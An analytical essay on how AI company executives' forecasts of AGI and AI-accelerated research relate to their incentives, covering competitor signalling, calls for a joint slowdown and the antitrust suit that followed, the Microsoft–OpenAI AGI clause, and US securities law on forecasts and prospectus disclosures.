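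A competitor can learn more from these goals than from a promise of AGI "soon", because each has a date and describes what the system should do. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Meeting the first goal on time makes the second more credible, but OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the goal. Someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

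OpenAI has kept the date of its second goal but changed the wording. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working alongside its staff. By September the company was again promising an "automated AI researcher", but one under human supervision. OpenAI could achieve the June version on time and still be a long way from a fully autonomous researcher. A competitor that remembered only the date could therefore overestimate how far behind it was.

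Altman said in 2025 that being open about OpenAI's goals was in the public interest. OpenAI wrote in September that it wanted to inform the public, encourage other companies to disclose similar information and help the field agree on how to measure progress. OpenAI was therefore addressing competitors too, but it was asking them to publish their figures, not to give up. These statements are weak evidence of its motives, since a company that wanted to frighten its rivals would be unlikely to say so in public.

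The details OpenAI disclosed are more informative. It reported that its agents did very little high-level planning, and that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. In the spending example, a follower that learns of such a setback should spend more. A lab trying to discourage its rivals would have preferred to keep quiet about the pause, although the incident may have made that difficult.

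There is no visible sign that OpenAI's date has driven competitors out of the field. Jeff Dean left Google to found a new AI company about ten months after OpenAI set its goals, and Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence the month before he left. Anthropic had strong reasons of its own to plan to use AI to build better AI, so that plan may not be a response to OpenAI. Deterrence would also be hard to detect, because nobody reports on the companies that people decided not to start.

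### Inviting competitors to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for limits on the pace of AI progress and asked rival laboratories to accept them too, so competitors were plainly an intended audience. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) reports that Altman replied "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". The four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

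People at the labs had been publicly discussing slowdowns for months before Amodei's essay. In June Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the incentives of competition "hard to escape" and proposed an international organisation that could help slow development when necessary. In July senior staff from several labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Less than a week before the essay, Pachocki wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

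The spending example shows why a lab might want company. Suppose the two labs are level and the prize is again worth $100 billion:

| Spending | Lab A's expected profit | Lab B's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both spend $25 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| Both spend $12.5 billion | $37.5 billion | $37.5 billion |
| A spends $12.5 billion, B spends $22.9 billion | $22.9 billion | $41.8 billion |

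If both labs halve their spending, each keeps its 50% chance of winning and saves $12.5 billion. The prize will probably arrive later, but at a discount rate of 20% both labs still gain if the delay is shorter than about 19 months. The labs could therefore profit from a joint slowdown even if they did not care about safety, so a call for everyone to slow down does not go against their own interests.

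A lab that slows down alone, as OpenAI did with its two-week pause, gives up more than one that slows down alongside its rivals, though restrictions on its work may set it back less than they seem to. In August, OpenAI placed new security restrictions on its Astra model, and the following week it used 59% less computing power for training experiments with models of that class. Work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

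Lab B also has a reason to break the agreement, since spending more would earn it another $4.3 billion. It would keep its word if it thought racing ahead would add more than $4.3 billion to its own expected losses from an AI disaster. A warning that dangerous AI is near can therefore keep labs in an agreement, but only if competitors believe it. If B suspects that A is exaggerating the danger to slow B down, B will keep racing. Independent evaluators inside both labs could help by assessing the danger and checking whether either lab was cheating.

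### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs say the companies coordinated mostly on 12 September, but began to do so with the July staff statement.

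This complaint differs from the usual one about premature announcements. Critics of IBM accused it of hurting competitors by announcing computers that were still early in development. Levy notes that such an announcement breaks antitrust law only if it is "knowingly false" and helps the company gain, keep or use market power. The subscribers complain that competitors acted together on Amodei's warning, so they do not need to show that it was false. Their lead lawyer even shares the fear, saying that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety.

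The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their case therefore depends on showing that the companies made an agreement. The public replies show that the executives shared an aim, but a slowdown also needs terms, such as how much to slow down and for how long. *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (The Business Times, 2026) reported the next day that it was unclear how far the companies would go.

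None of the four companies had responded to the Associated Press by the day after the suit was filed. Amodei had anticipated the legal problem in his essay and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

A waiver could be hard to get. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies, because they could collude and stifle competition. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and asked why the industry's leaders would want rules that could bankrupt them. They may want such rules because binding every lab would let each slow down without losing ground to the others.

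## Reasons to play down AGI or redefine it

Executives do not always gain by making AGI sound close. If customers expect a new model to be AGI, they may be disappointed by one they would otherwise have liked. Talk of AGI can also frighten voters who think it will take their jobs, and they may demand taxes or limits on automation. Discussing jobs in June 2023, Sam Altman predicted that the world would get "way wealthier" and that people would find new things to do (Prakash, 2023, *Even OpenAI CEO Sam Altman thinks people are going a little too*).

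Executives also have a legal reason for caution. If an AI system causes harm, the victims could argue that the company should have foreseen the danger, and quote the chief executive's earlier statements about the system's power as evidence.

Playing down AGI may also help a company avoid regulation. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, accused Altman of playing it down for this reason. Tegmark said it was smarter for companies to discuss AGI "in private with their investors". In the two-audience model described earlier, keeping the discussion private could backfire, because investors have less reason to trust a claim that no longer risks regulation.

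### The contract that turned on AGI

For almost seven years, OpenAI also had a contract under which achieving AGI would have changed what it owed Microsoft, its largest investor. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The contract later became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. It used OpenAI's usual definition of AGI, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained* explains that OpenAI's board would decide when a system met that definition, and that Microsoft would have no rights to the system.

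Microsoft and OpenAI added a financial test in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* describes a "Sufficient AGI" clause, under which Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights if OpenAI's board determined that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits investors were entitled to. The Information reported that this maximum was $92 billion for Microsoft and about $100 billion for the earliest investors together.

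Under this test, the board could have made its decision before OpenAI had earned any of the $100 billion, provided Microsoft approved the method of calculation. Some accounts of the test leave out the word "could". The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reported that the systems needed to generate the money, and noted that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

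By 2025 Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause, and it had leverage because OpenAI needed its approval to restructure. Altman suggested that AGI was close. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed this as "AGI hype" and said the real test would be world economic growth of 10% a year. Each man's view suited his company, because an early date for AGI made OpenAI's threat to cut Microsoft off more credible, while Nadella's test would probably have protected Microsoft for many years.

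OpenAI and Microsoft settled in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if the panel verified one. Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. It also gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

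The companies reported no change to the definition or the process in February 2026, but rewrote the deal two months later, as Microsoft (2026) announced:

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same share through 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
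| Cloud companies that can sell access to OpenAI's models | Only Microsoft until AGI | Any |

Under the October terms, a verified AGI declaration could have been worth billions of dollars a year to OpenAI. The company was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. At OpenAI's late-2026 revenue pace of $50 billion a year, ending those payments would save it $10 billion a year. Microsoft would lose the same amount but indirectly recover about $2.7 billion through its roughly 27% stake in OpenAI.

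The test was vague, given how much money depended on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* pointed out that the companies had not announced who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. Reuters contrasted this with catastrophe bonds, which pass disaster risk to investors. After expensive disputes, their issuers moved towards triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place.

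The April terms removed the problem by making the payments independent of AGI. Willison (2026) concluded in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the clause was dead. GeekWire, citing The Information, reports that the payments are capped at $38 billion.

OpenAI may have another deal that depends on AGI. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) described terms, still under negotiation in February, that would make $35 billion of Amazon's money conditional on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. GeekWire found that Amazon's filing conceals the actual milestone. If the report is right, OpenAI has only a weak reason to declare AGI early, because it could also get the money by listing its shares.

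### How Altman's wording changed

Altman has played AGI up and down several times since 2023. In June of that year he called AI "wildly overhyped in the short term", but said people were probably undervaluing it in the long term. He may simply have thought people expected too much of early products such as ChatGPT. The remark also suited OpenAI, whose biggest promised rewards were years away, because it excused the limits of current products without lowering the value of future ones.

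In December 2024, Sam Altman guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought but "matter much less", the journalist Alex Heath reported. This fits OpenAI's description the following March of the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". But a less consequential AGI would also give regulators less to worry about and be easier for OpenAI to declare. At the time, declaring AGI could still have cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's later technology.

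In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and two weeks later he told excited followers to cut their expectations "100x", according to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*. The two statements are consistent, because a company can know how to build something it has not built. Rumours that OpenAI already had AGI were spreading, and he had good reason to deny them. However, hints from OpenAI's own staff had fed the rumours, so the company benefited from the excitement before he limited the possible disappointment.

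GPT-5 disappointed many people when OpenAI released it in August 2025. That month Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". His criticism was reasonable, because researchers had disagreed for years about what the term means. But dismissing the term also makes it harder for critics to complain that GPT-5 fell short of AGI.

The Microsoft contract explains the August remark less well. OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI only if the term meant something, so dismissing the term weakened the company's position in the negotiations. GeekWire reported that OpenAI and Microsoft signed a preliminary agreement on 11 September. Altman might have wanted to reassure Microsoft before then, but no evidence shows that he did.

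In late 2025, Altman said on a podcast that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and proposed moving on to superintelligence, Windows Central reported. "Okay, fine, we built AGIs," he said. He may have meant that AI had passed some people's definitions without changing the world much. The remark also let him claim that OpenAI had met its founding goal and offer investors a new one. If he meant it literally, OpenAI had a strong financial reason to ask the expert panel to agree. But in February 2026, a joint statement with Microsoft (OpenAI, 2026) described the revenue share as unchanged, so no panel had verified AGI by then.

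Altman was just as inconsistent in early 2026. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but a few days later called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that many medium-sized breakthroughs were still needed, according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. This could have been a loose remark that he honestly corrected, but it also got OpenAI publicity for a bold claim that it then didn't have to defend.

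In February, Sam Altman said in New Delhi that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026). After OpenAI announced that it was raising $110 billion, he told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing" and that the company was therefore not signing new deals that would end when AGI arrived. Avoiding such deals is consistent with believing the forecast, but the forecast also helped justify the money OpenAI was raising.

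By July he was saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", Fortune (2026) reported. The singularity is the point at which AI surpasses people. AI had improved quickly, and he said superintelligence had seemed a distant dream a decade earlier. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to want to be seen as the company that brought about the singularity.

### Moving the date, lowering the bar, changing the word

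Critics may describe all these changes as moving the goalposts, but an executive can change the date, the definition or only the name.

A listener can tell whether an executive has moved the date only by comparing forecasts that use the same definition. Altman suggested in late 2024 that AGI might arrive in 2025. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Altman told the newspaper Die Welt he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 AI could not do things that people cannot. The second forecast isn't clearly a five-year delay, because it describes more advanced AI than many definitions of AGI require and gives a date by which he felt confident, not his best guess.

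An executive lowers the bar for AGI by applying the term to a system that would not meet the old definition. Altman probably did this in his podcast remark. OpenAI's definition requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, but a few months before the podcast he told Die Welt only that he could imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of the economy's tasks "in the not very distant future". That forecast is not conclusive, because AI may be able to do more work than businesses give it. But almost a year after the podcast, OpenAI's agents still needed human help with many of their longer research tasks.

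Altman also said of AGI on the podcast that "we never defined that". Willison shows that OpenAI published its definition in April 2018. A fairer complaint would have been that the definition was too vague to measure.

A new definition can also be easier to meet in some cases and harder in others. An AI system might earn $100 billion by writing software and still be worse than people at most other jobs, so it would pass the 2023 profit test but fail the original definition. Another system might outperform people at nearly everything but earn much less because competitors offered the same thing cheaply.

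When an executive switches terms, a listener can compare the two definitions to see what has changed. Dario Amodei prefers "powerful AI" to AGI, but he has described in detail what it would be able to do, so the new term makes his forecasts easier to check. The meaning of "superintelligence" has been less stable. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had described it as AI smarter than all humans combined. In the Die Welt interview, Altman said that AI making scientific discoveries people could not make on their own would start to feel like superintelligence. A system could do that in one field without being smarter than all of humanity, so Altman had lowered the standard for this term too.

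OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is another replacement for AGI. Altman and Jakub Pachocki said they would "define what that means" instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. The Decoder objects that this lets them choose whatever goal they like. But if OpenAI settles the definition before announcing success, outsiders can more easily judge whether AI is running research projects than whether it is generally intelligent.

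### When every claim looks self-serving

A critic can find a selfish motive for everything Altman said. They can say Altman calls AGI near to raise money, and plays it down to avoid regulation or prepare customers for a weak product. If self-interest explains both kinds of statement equally well, neither is evidence of self-interest, and the incentive argument cannot be used to predict what he will say next.

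A critic who treats an executive's statement that AGI is coming soon as evidence of salesmanship has to treat a statement that it is not coming soon as evidence against it. Suppose a listener thinks an executive is equally likely to be strategic or candid, and that a strategic executive would tell investors "soon" 80% of the time and a candid one 50% of the time. Hearing "soon" should raise the listener's estimate that the executive is strategic from 50% to about 62%, and hearing "not soon" should lower it to about 29%.

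The critic might reply that the strategic executive says "soon" to regulators only 20% of the time. If half the statements are for each audience, the strategic executive says "soon" 50% of the time overall, as often as the candid one, so counting forecasts alone reveals nothing about the motive. Recording the audience as well can reveal a lot, since four independent statements that all fit the strategic pattern would raise the suspicion that the executive is strategic from 50% to about 87%. This works only if the critic decides which incentive should dominate before looking at what the executive said.

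The Microsoft contract allows a rough test of this kind. Until April 2026, OpenAI could have saved billions by getting a panel to agree that it had built AGI. If that incentive had been Altman's main reason for bold claims, his claims should have become more modest once it disappeared. Instead, he announced the singularity three months later. AI had improved in the meantime, which could have hidden a small effect, but the contract was probably not his main reason.

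Microsoft's statements about AGI do not reliably match its incentives under its contract with OpenAI. Nadella's doubts about AGI fit the company's interest in avoiding a declaration that AGI has been achieved. But in February 2026, when verified AGI would still have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, forecast that AI would soon automate most office tasks. His interest in selling AI products explains that forecast better than the contract does.

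A fundraising theory fits Altman's claims in February 2026, when OpenAI was raising $110 billion. It fits January 2025 less well, because he told his social media followers to lower their expectations in the same month that he helped launch the costly Stargate project. Those followers were not the project's main investors, but investors could read the post too. A few quotations cannot settle the matter, because journalists are more likely to report striking ones. A better test would be to collect all of his forecasts over a period and measure how the dates shifted.

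## What securities law says about AI promises

US securities law covers what companies and their executives tell people who buy the company's shares. The SEC, the federal securities regulator, can punish violations, and investors can sue for their losses. A forecast does not break the law just because it turns out to be wrong. Liability usually depends on whether the speaker misstated a fact or claimed a belief they did not hold, and investors have to prove more in some settings than in others.

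### Fraud and vague optimism

The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of shares and other securities. It also forbids half-truths, which mislead by leaving out something important. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. An investor who sues under it must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, that the investor relied on it, and that it caused a loss.

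A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on how likely the event is and how much it would matter. An AGI date could easily pass that test. In the earlier valuation example, moving AGI from ten years away to three added more than $400 billion to the lab's value, even though the lab had only a 20% chance of success.

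Vague claims are harder to sue over because courts dismiss promotional talk as puffery when it is too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. Masayoshi Son's "very, very soon" probably qualifies, since nobody could say when it had become false. "AGI by 2027" has a deadline, but a company could still argue that AGI means too many different things for the claim to be false. A clear definition makes a forecast more useful to listeners but increases the speaker's legal risk. Dario Amodei's detailed description of "powerful AI", for example, would leave him less room to argue that the term is ambiguous.

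Investors who sue often find it hardest to show what the executive was thinking. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court required investors to present facts that make deliberate or reckless deception at least as convincing an explanation as an innocent one. Sincere overoptimism, which is common among founders, is an innocent explanation, so an investor whose only evidence is a missed date would probably lose. An email in which the executive privately predicted a much later date would make the case much stronger.

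### When an opinion is misleading

"We believe AGI will arrive by 2027" is an opinion, and the leading case on opinions is *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts were legal, but the government later accused it of taking illegal payments from drug makers. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it is wrong. A company can still be liable for an opinion in three situations, which would apply to an AGI forecast as follows:

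- The executive does not believe the forecast. For example, they tell investors 2027 but privately expect 2035.
- The forecast contains a false fact. An executive might say that AGI will arrive by 2027 "because our model already does our researchers' work" when it does not.
- The executive leaves out facts about the basis for the forecast, and investors would be misled without them. The company's own forecasting team might have concluded that 2027 was almost impossible.

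The Court added that leaving out some contrary evidence does not always make an opinion misleading, because investors know that opinions often rest on mixed evidence. An executive would not have to mention every researcher who disagreed.

An executive who sees a 20% chance of AGI by 2027 would misstate that belief by saying "I expect AGI by 2027". "AGI could arrive by 2027" would be true, although investors might take it as the same promise. An executive might choose "could" either to be accurate or to reduce legal risk, so the choice is weak evidence of honesty.

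### Stricter liability for a prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is much stricter than Rule 10b-5. It covers the registration statement, which a company files before selling shares to the public and which includes the prospectus. If the filing contains a false material statement or a misleading omission when it takes effect, buyers can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them, and usually without having read the filing. Directors, the banks that sell the shares and the executives who sign the filing are also liable, but unlike the company, they can avoid liability by showing that they investigated carefully.

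If a court found such an error in Anthropic's prospectus after the shares had fallen to $60, investors who had paid the offer price of $83 could recover up to $23 a share. If buyers of all 980 million shares in the offering had the same loss, the total would be about $22.5 billion. The company could reduce this by proving that something else caused part of the fall, such as a general drop in AI shares.

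*Omnicare* was a Section 11 case, so even under this strict rule, a company that sincerely predicted AGI by 2027 in its prospectus, and was open about its reasons, would not be liable just because the prediction proved wrong.

### The safe harbour for forecasts

Congress gave forecasts extra protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. The Act's safe harbour covers forward-looking statements, which concern future results, plans or events. An investor's suit over such a statement fails if the company identified it as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without those warnings, the investor must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading, not just that the speaker was reckless.

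Congress excluded first public offerings and companies that do not yet file regular reports with the SEC from the safe harbour for forecasts. Those companies can sometimes rely on an older, judge-made doctrine that specific warnings can stop a forecast from misleading a reasonable investor. The safe harbour does not stop the SEC from bringing a case, and it does not cover false statements about the present.

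| Where an executive says "AGI by 2027" | Main rule | Statutory safe harbour? | An investor's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a podcast, while the company is private | Rule 10b-5 | No | Showing that they bought shares because of the remark |
| In a private pitch | Rule 10b-5 | No | Showing that the executive was dishonest or reckless |
| In the prospectus for a first public offering | Section 11 and Rule 10b-5 | No | Showing that the opinion was insincere or had a false or misleading basis |
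| On a listed company's earnings call | Rule 10b-5 | Yes | Overcoming the company's warnings and proving actual knowledge |

If a company's shares trade in an efficient market, a court can presume that an investor who sues over an earnings call relied on the executive's public statement, because the statement would have affected the share price. An investor in a private company usually has to prove reliance directly. Reliance is easier to prove when the executive pitched to the investor in person than when the investor heard the claim on a podcast.

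When a company lists its shares, its executives can therefore gain the safe harbour's protection for their forecasts, even though many more people can then buy shares because of those forecasts. OpenAI is still private, so Sam Altman's forecasts fall outside the safe harbour. Anthropic could begin using it for ordinary forecasts after listing in November 2026. So could SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business and went public in June, according to CBS News.

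### What the SEC has punished

"AI washing" means making false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases against two investment advisers (SEC, 2024). It found that Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data to make its AI better at picking investments, but did not have the AI it described. It also found that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

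Presto Automation sold a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. SEC (2025) found that the company initially failed to disclose that another firm owned and ran the speech recognition. Presto later introduced its own version and said it eliminated the need for human order-takers, although people had to help with the vast majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine because Presto had cooperated and taken steps to fix the problem.

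Securities fraud law also applies to private fundraising, as the case over the shopping app Nate shows. In *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), the SEC accuses the company's founder of raising more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases without human involvement. In a parallel criminal case, federal prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand, according to *The First Real Test*, a review of AI disclosure cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel describes the case as the first over AI disclosures to head towards trial instead of a settlement, so it could show how far this kind of liability extends.

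False claims in a prospectus can also lead to prison. Kubient, an advertising technology company, said in its IPO documents that its AI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and stopped far more fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that the company had analysed no actual data. Quinn Emanuel reports that Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

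In May 2026, the SEC sued Nathan Fuller, a Texas cryptocurrency trader (SEC, 2026). The agency accuses him of raising $12.3 million with fake AI trading bots and a guarantee of profits above 100% in as little as 21 days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Man Ran $12.3 Million AI-Based Crypto Scheme, SEC Says* (2026). The alleged guarantee concerned future profits, but the SEC can also try to prove that the bots did not exist.

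The case closest to a timeline claim is the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026). GenesisAI raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors for an online marketplace for AI products, and projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024. The SEC alleged that the company and its founder, Cheishvili, should have known that the projections had no reasonable basis, partly because the marketplace stayed in testing until 2022 and was never commercially viable. They settled without admitting the allegations. Cheishvili agreed to pay a total of about $109,000, roughly 2% of the money raised.

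The GenesisAI case shows that the SEC can punish a forecast without proving that the speaker lied. The SEC used Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which covers people who obtain money through misleading statements and requires only negligence. In principle, it could use the same provision against an executive who raised money by carelessly promising AGI by 2027. But the GenesisAI forecast was about revenue, which is measurable, and the SEC could compare it with the state of the company's marketplace. Showing that an AGI date had no reasonable basis would be much harder when independent forecasters and researchers had published similar dates.

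The other cases mainly concern what a product could do at the time. Regulators can find a call centre or count the orders that needed human help, but they can't inspect a future AI system. This gives executives a reason to exaggerate about the future rather than the present. Altman's remark that "we basically have built AGI" was legally riskier in this respect than a prediction, because it described the present.

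Investors are bringing more cases of their own. Quinn Emanuel cites counts of seven AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The increase may be partly because more companies are talking about AI.

### The shareholder suit against Tesla

Investors sued Tesla and Musk in 2023, claiming that the company had inflated its share price by overstating how safe and effective its self-driving technology was and how soon it would work. A federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in September 2024 but gave the investors a chance to amend it. The judge treated statements about Tesla's plans as protected forecasts and found that the investors had not adequately shown that other statements were false or that Musk knew they were.

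The judge did not decide whether Musk's forecasts were reasonable, so the dismissal is not evidence that he was a reliable forecaster.

### How Anthropic changed its wording

Anthropic had to be more careful in its prospectus, because the safe harbour did not apply. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, lists Amodei as chief executive and a contact for the company. Over the next two weeks, the company changed what it told investors about how much AI was speeding up its research.

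The relevant passage concerns a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". It can be met, for example, if AI's contribution to research helps double the pace of progress, so that a year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the passage. The table places them beside the company's other statements and Amodei's essay on slowing AI development.

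| Date in 2026 | Source | What Anthropic or Amodei said about acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2" |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay | AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about summer, because it was helping to build its successors |
| 26 October | Original prospectus | The company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it happened |
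| 2 November | First amendment | The company had missed an acceleration before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Document accompanying the Mythos 5.2 model | The company did not think this model met the threshold, but was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress |

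In September, Amodei was more definite in public about acceleration than Anthropic was in its first prospectus six weeks later. However, he was describing AI progress in general, while the prospectus passage concerned Anthropic's ability to notice a change in its own progress. By 10 November the company had moved much closer to his position, and it listed its shares nine days later.

The final wording states its conclusion boldly, but Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The determination depends partly on Anthropic's unpublished internal forecasts, which makes it harder to check than the company's 2025 forecast that powerful AI would arrive by January 2029.

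The change could have helped sell shares. Self-improving AI is central to Anthropic's business plan, so the company was warning investors about something it also hoped to achieve. An investor who read that the threshold was near could have concluded that the plan was working.

There is good evidence that Anthropic did not invent the acceleration for investors. METR had access to the unredacted August report and calculated that its figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of double. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. METR's separate assessment, published in November, also put the pace at about twice the earlier rate. Anthropic was therefore close enough to the threshold that a small change in the evidence, or in its expectations, could change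 the conclusion about whether it had crossed.

Anthropic also did little to publicise the decision. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. That would be strange for a marketing campaign, but restrictions on publicity during the offering may have discouraged an announcement. Meeting the threshold brings extra work under Anthropic's policy, such as recording critical AI development activity and systematically assessing whether its models behave as intended.

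### Do long risk sections inform investors?

Anthropic's warnings about acceleration were part of a long list of risks in its IPO filing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, reports that risks took up about 30% of the 240,000-word filing. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take more than four and a half hours. The IPO expert Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common in such filings, so the length alone does not show that Anthropic was unusually worried or candid.

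Companies have a legal reason to list every risk, because if one comes true, investors will find it harder to argue that the company hid it. Anthropic warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A company worried about lawsuits may include a warning because its lawyers want it, whether or not its executives consider the danger likely.

Chakravorti found that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned people's overreliance on AI once and never mentioned the loss of human skills. He argues that Anthropic presents harms as possible costs to shareholders and says little about what other people might suffer. Mowshowitz complains that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks it played down the danger to sound more like a normal business. If he is right, investors reading the prospectus would get a less alarming account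 than readers of Amodei's essays.

Specific warnings are more useful, and the law gives companies a reason to update them. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a case against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet had told investors that its risks had not materially changed, although it had already discovered a security flaw that exposed users' data. The court held that describing a risk as merely possible can mislead investors if it has already come true.

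Anthropic's first amendment shows how this can give investors better information than many pages of general warnings. In October the company warned that it might fail to notice an acceleration in time, and in November it admitted that this had already happened.

In the first amendment, Anthropic also told investors that it did not expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human supervision, even if that became technically possible (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*). This matters to an investor who expects very fast growth from self-improving AI, because human supervision could slow that growth.

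The same amendment also gave figures that helped investors judge the company's optimism. Anthropic reported about $895 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is more than 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, so the company would need to grow a great deal to pay for them, even with the cost spread over many years.

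### What the quiet period limits

The quiet period is the time around a public offering when securities law restricts what a company can say. Before filing a registration statement, a company generally may not offer its shares to the public. The SEC can treat publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer, even if it doesn't mention a sale. After filing, the company can pitch to investors in person, but its written offers must follow special rules. Companies usually stay cautious for 25 days after the offering begins.

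The rules are especially strict about forecasts by companies going public for the first time. An SEC exemption lets such a company continue to publish ordinary factual information for its customers, but not forward-looking statements. The exemption for companies that already report to the SEC covers both.

Executives can still say a lot under these limits. Another exemption can cover statements made more than 30 days before the filing if they do not mention the offering. Amodei published his September essay 44 days before Anthropic filed. He published a second essay on slowing AI in November, just before or just after the company listed. An essay calling for new laws is not obviously an advertisement for shares, even if it makes readers think the company's technology is extremely powerful.

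OpenAI filed confidentially for its own offering in June 2026, and Altman said the following month that the world was in the singularity. The company does not plan to list until 2027, so he may face tighter limits on what he can say closer to the sale. If he makes fewer bold claims then, that would be weak evidence that he has changed his mind, because his lawyers will probably have asked him to say less.

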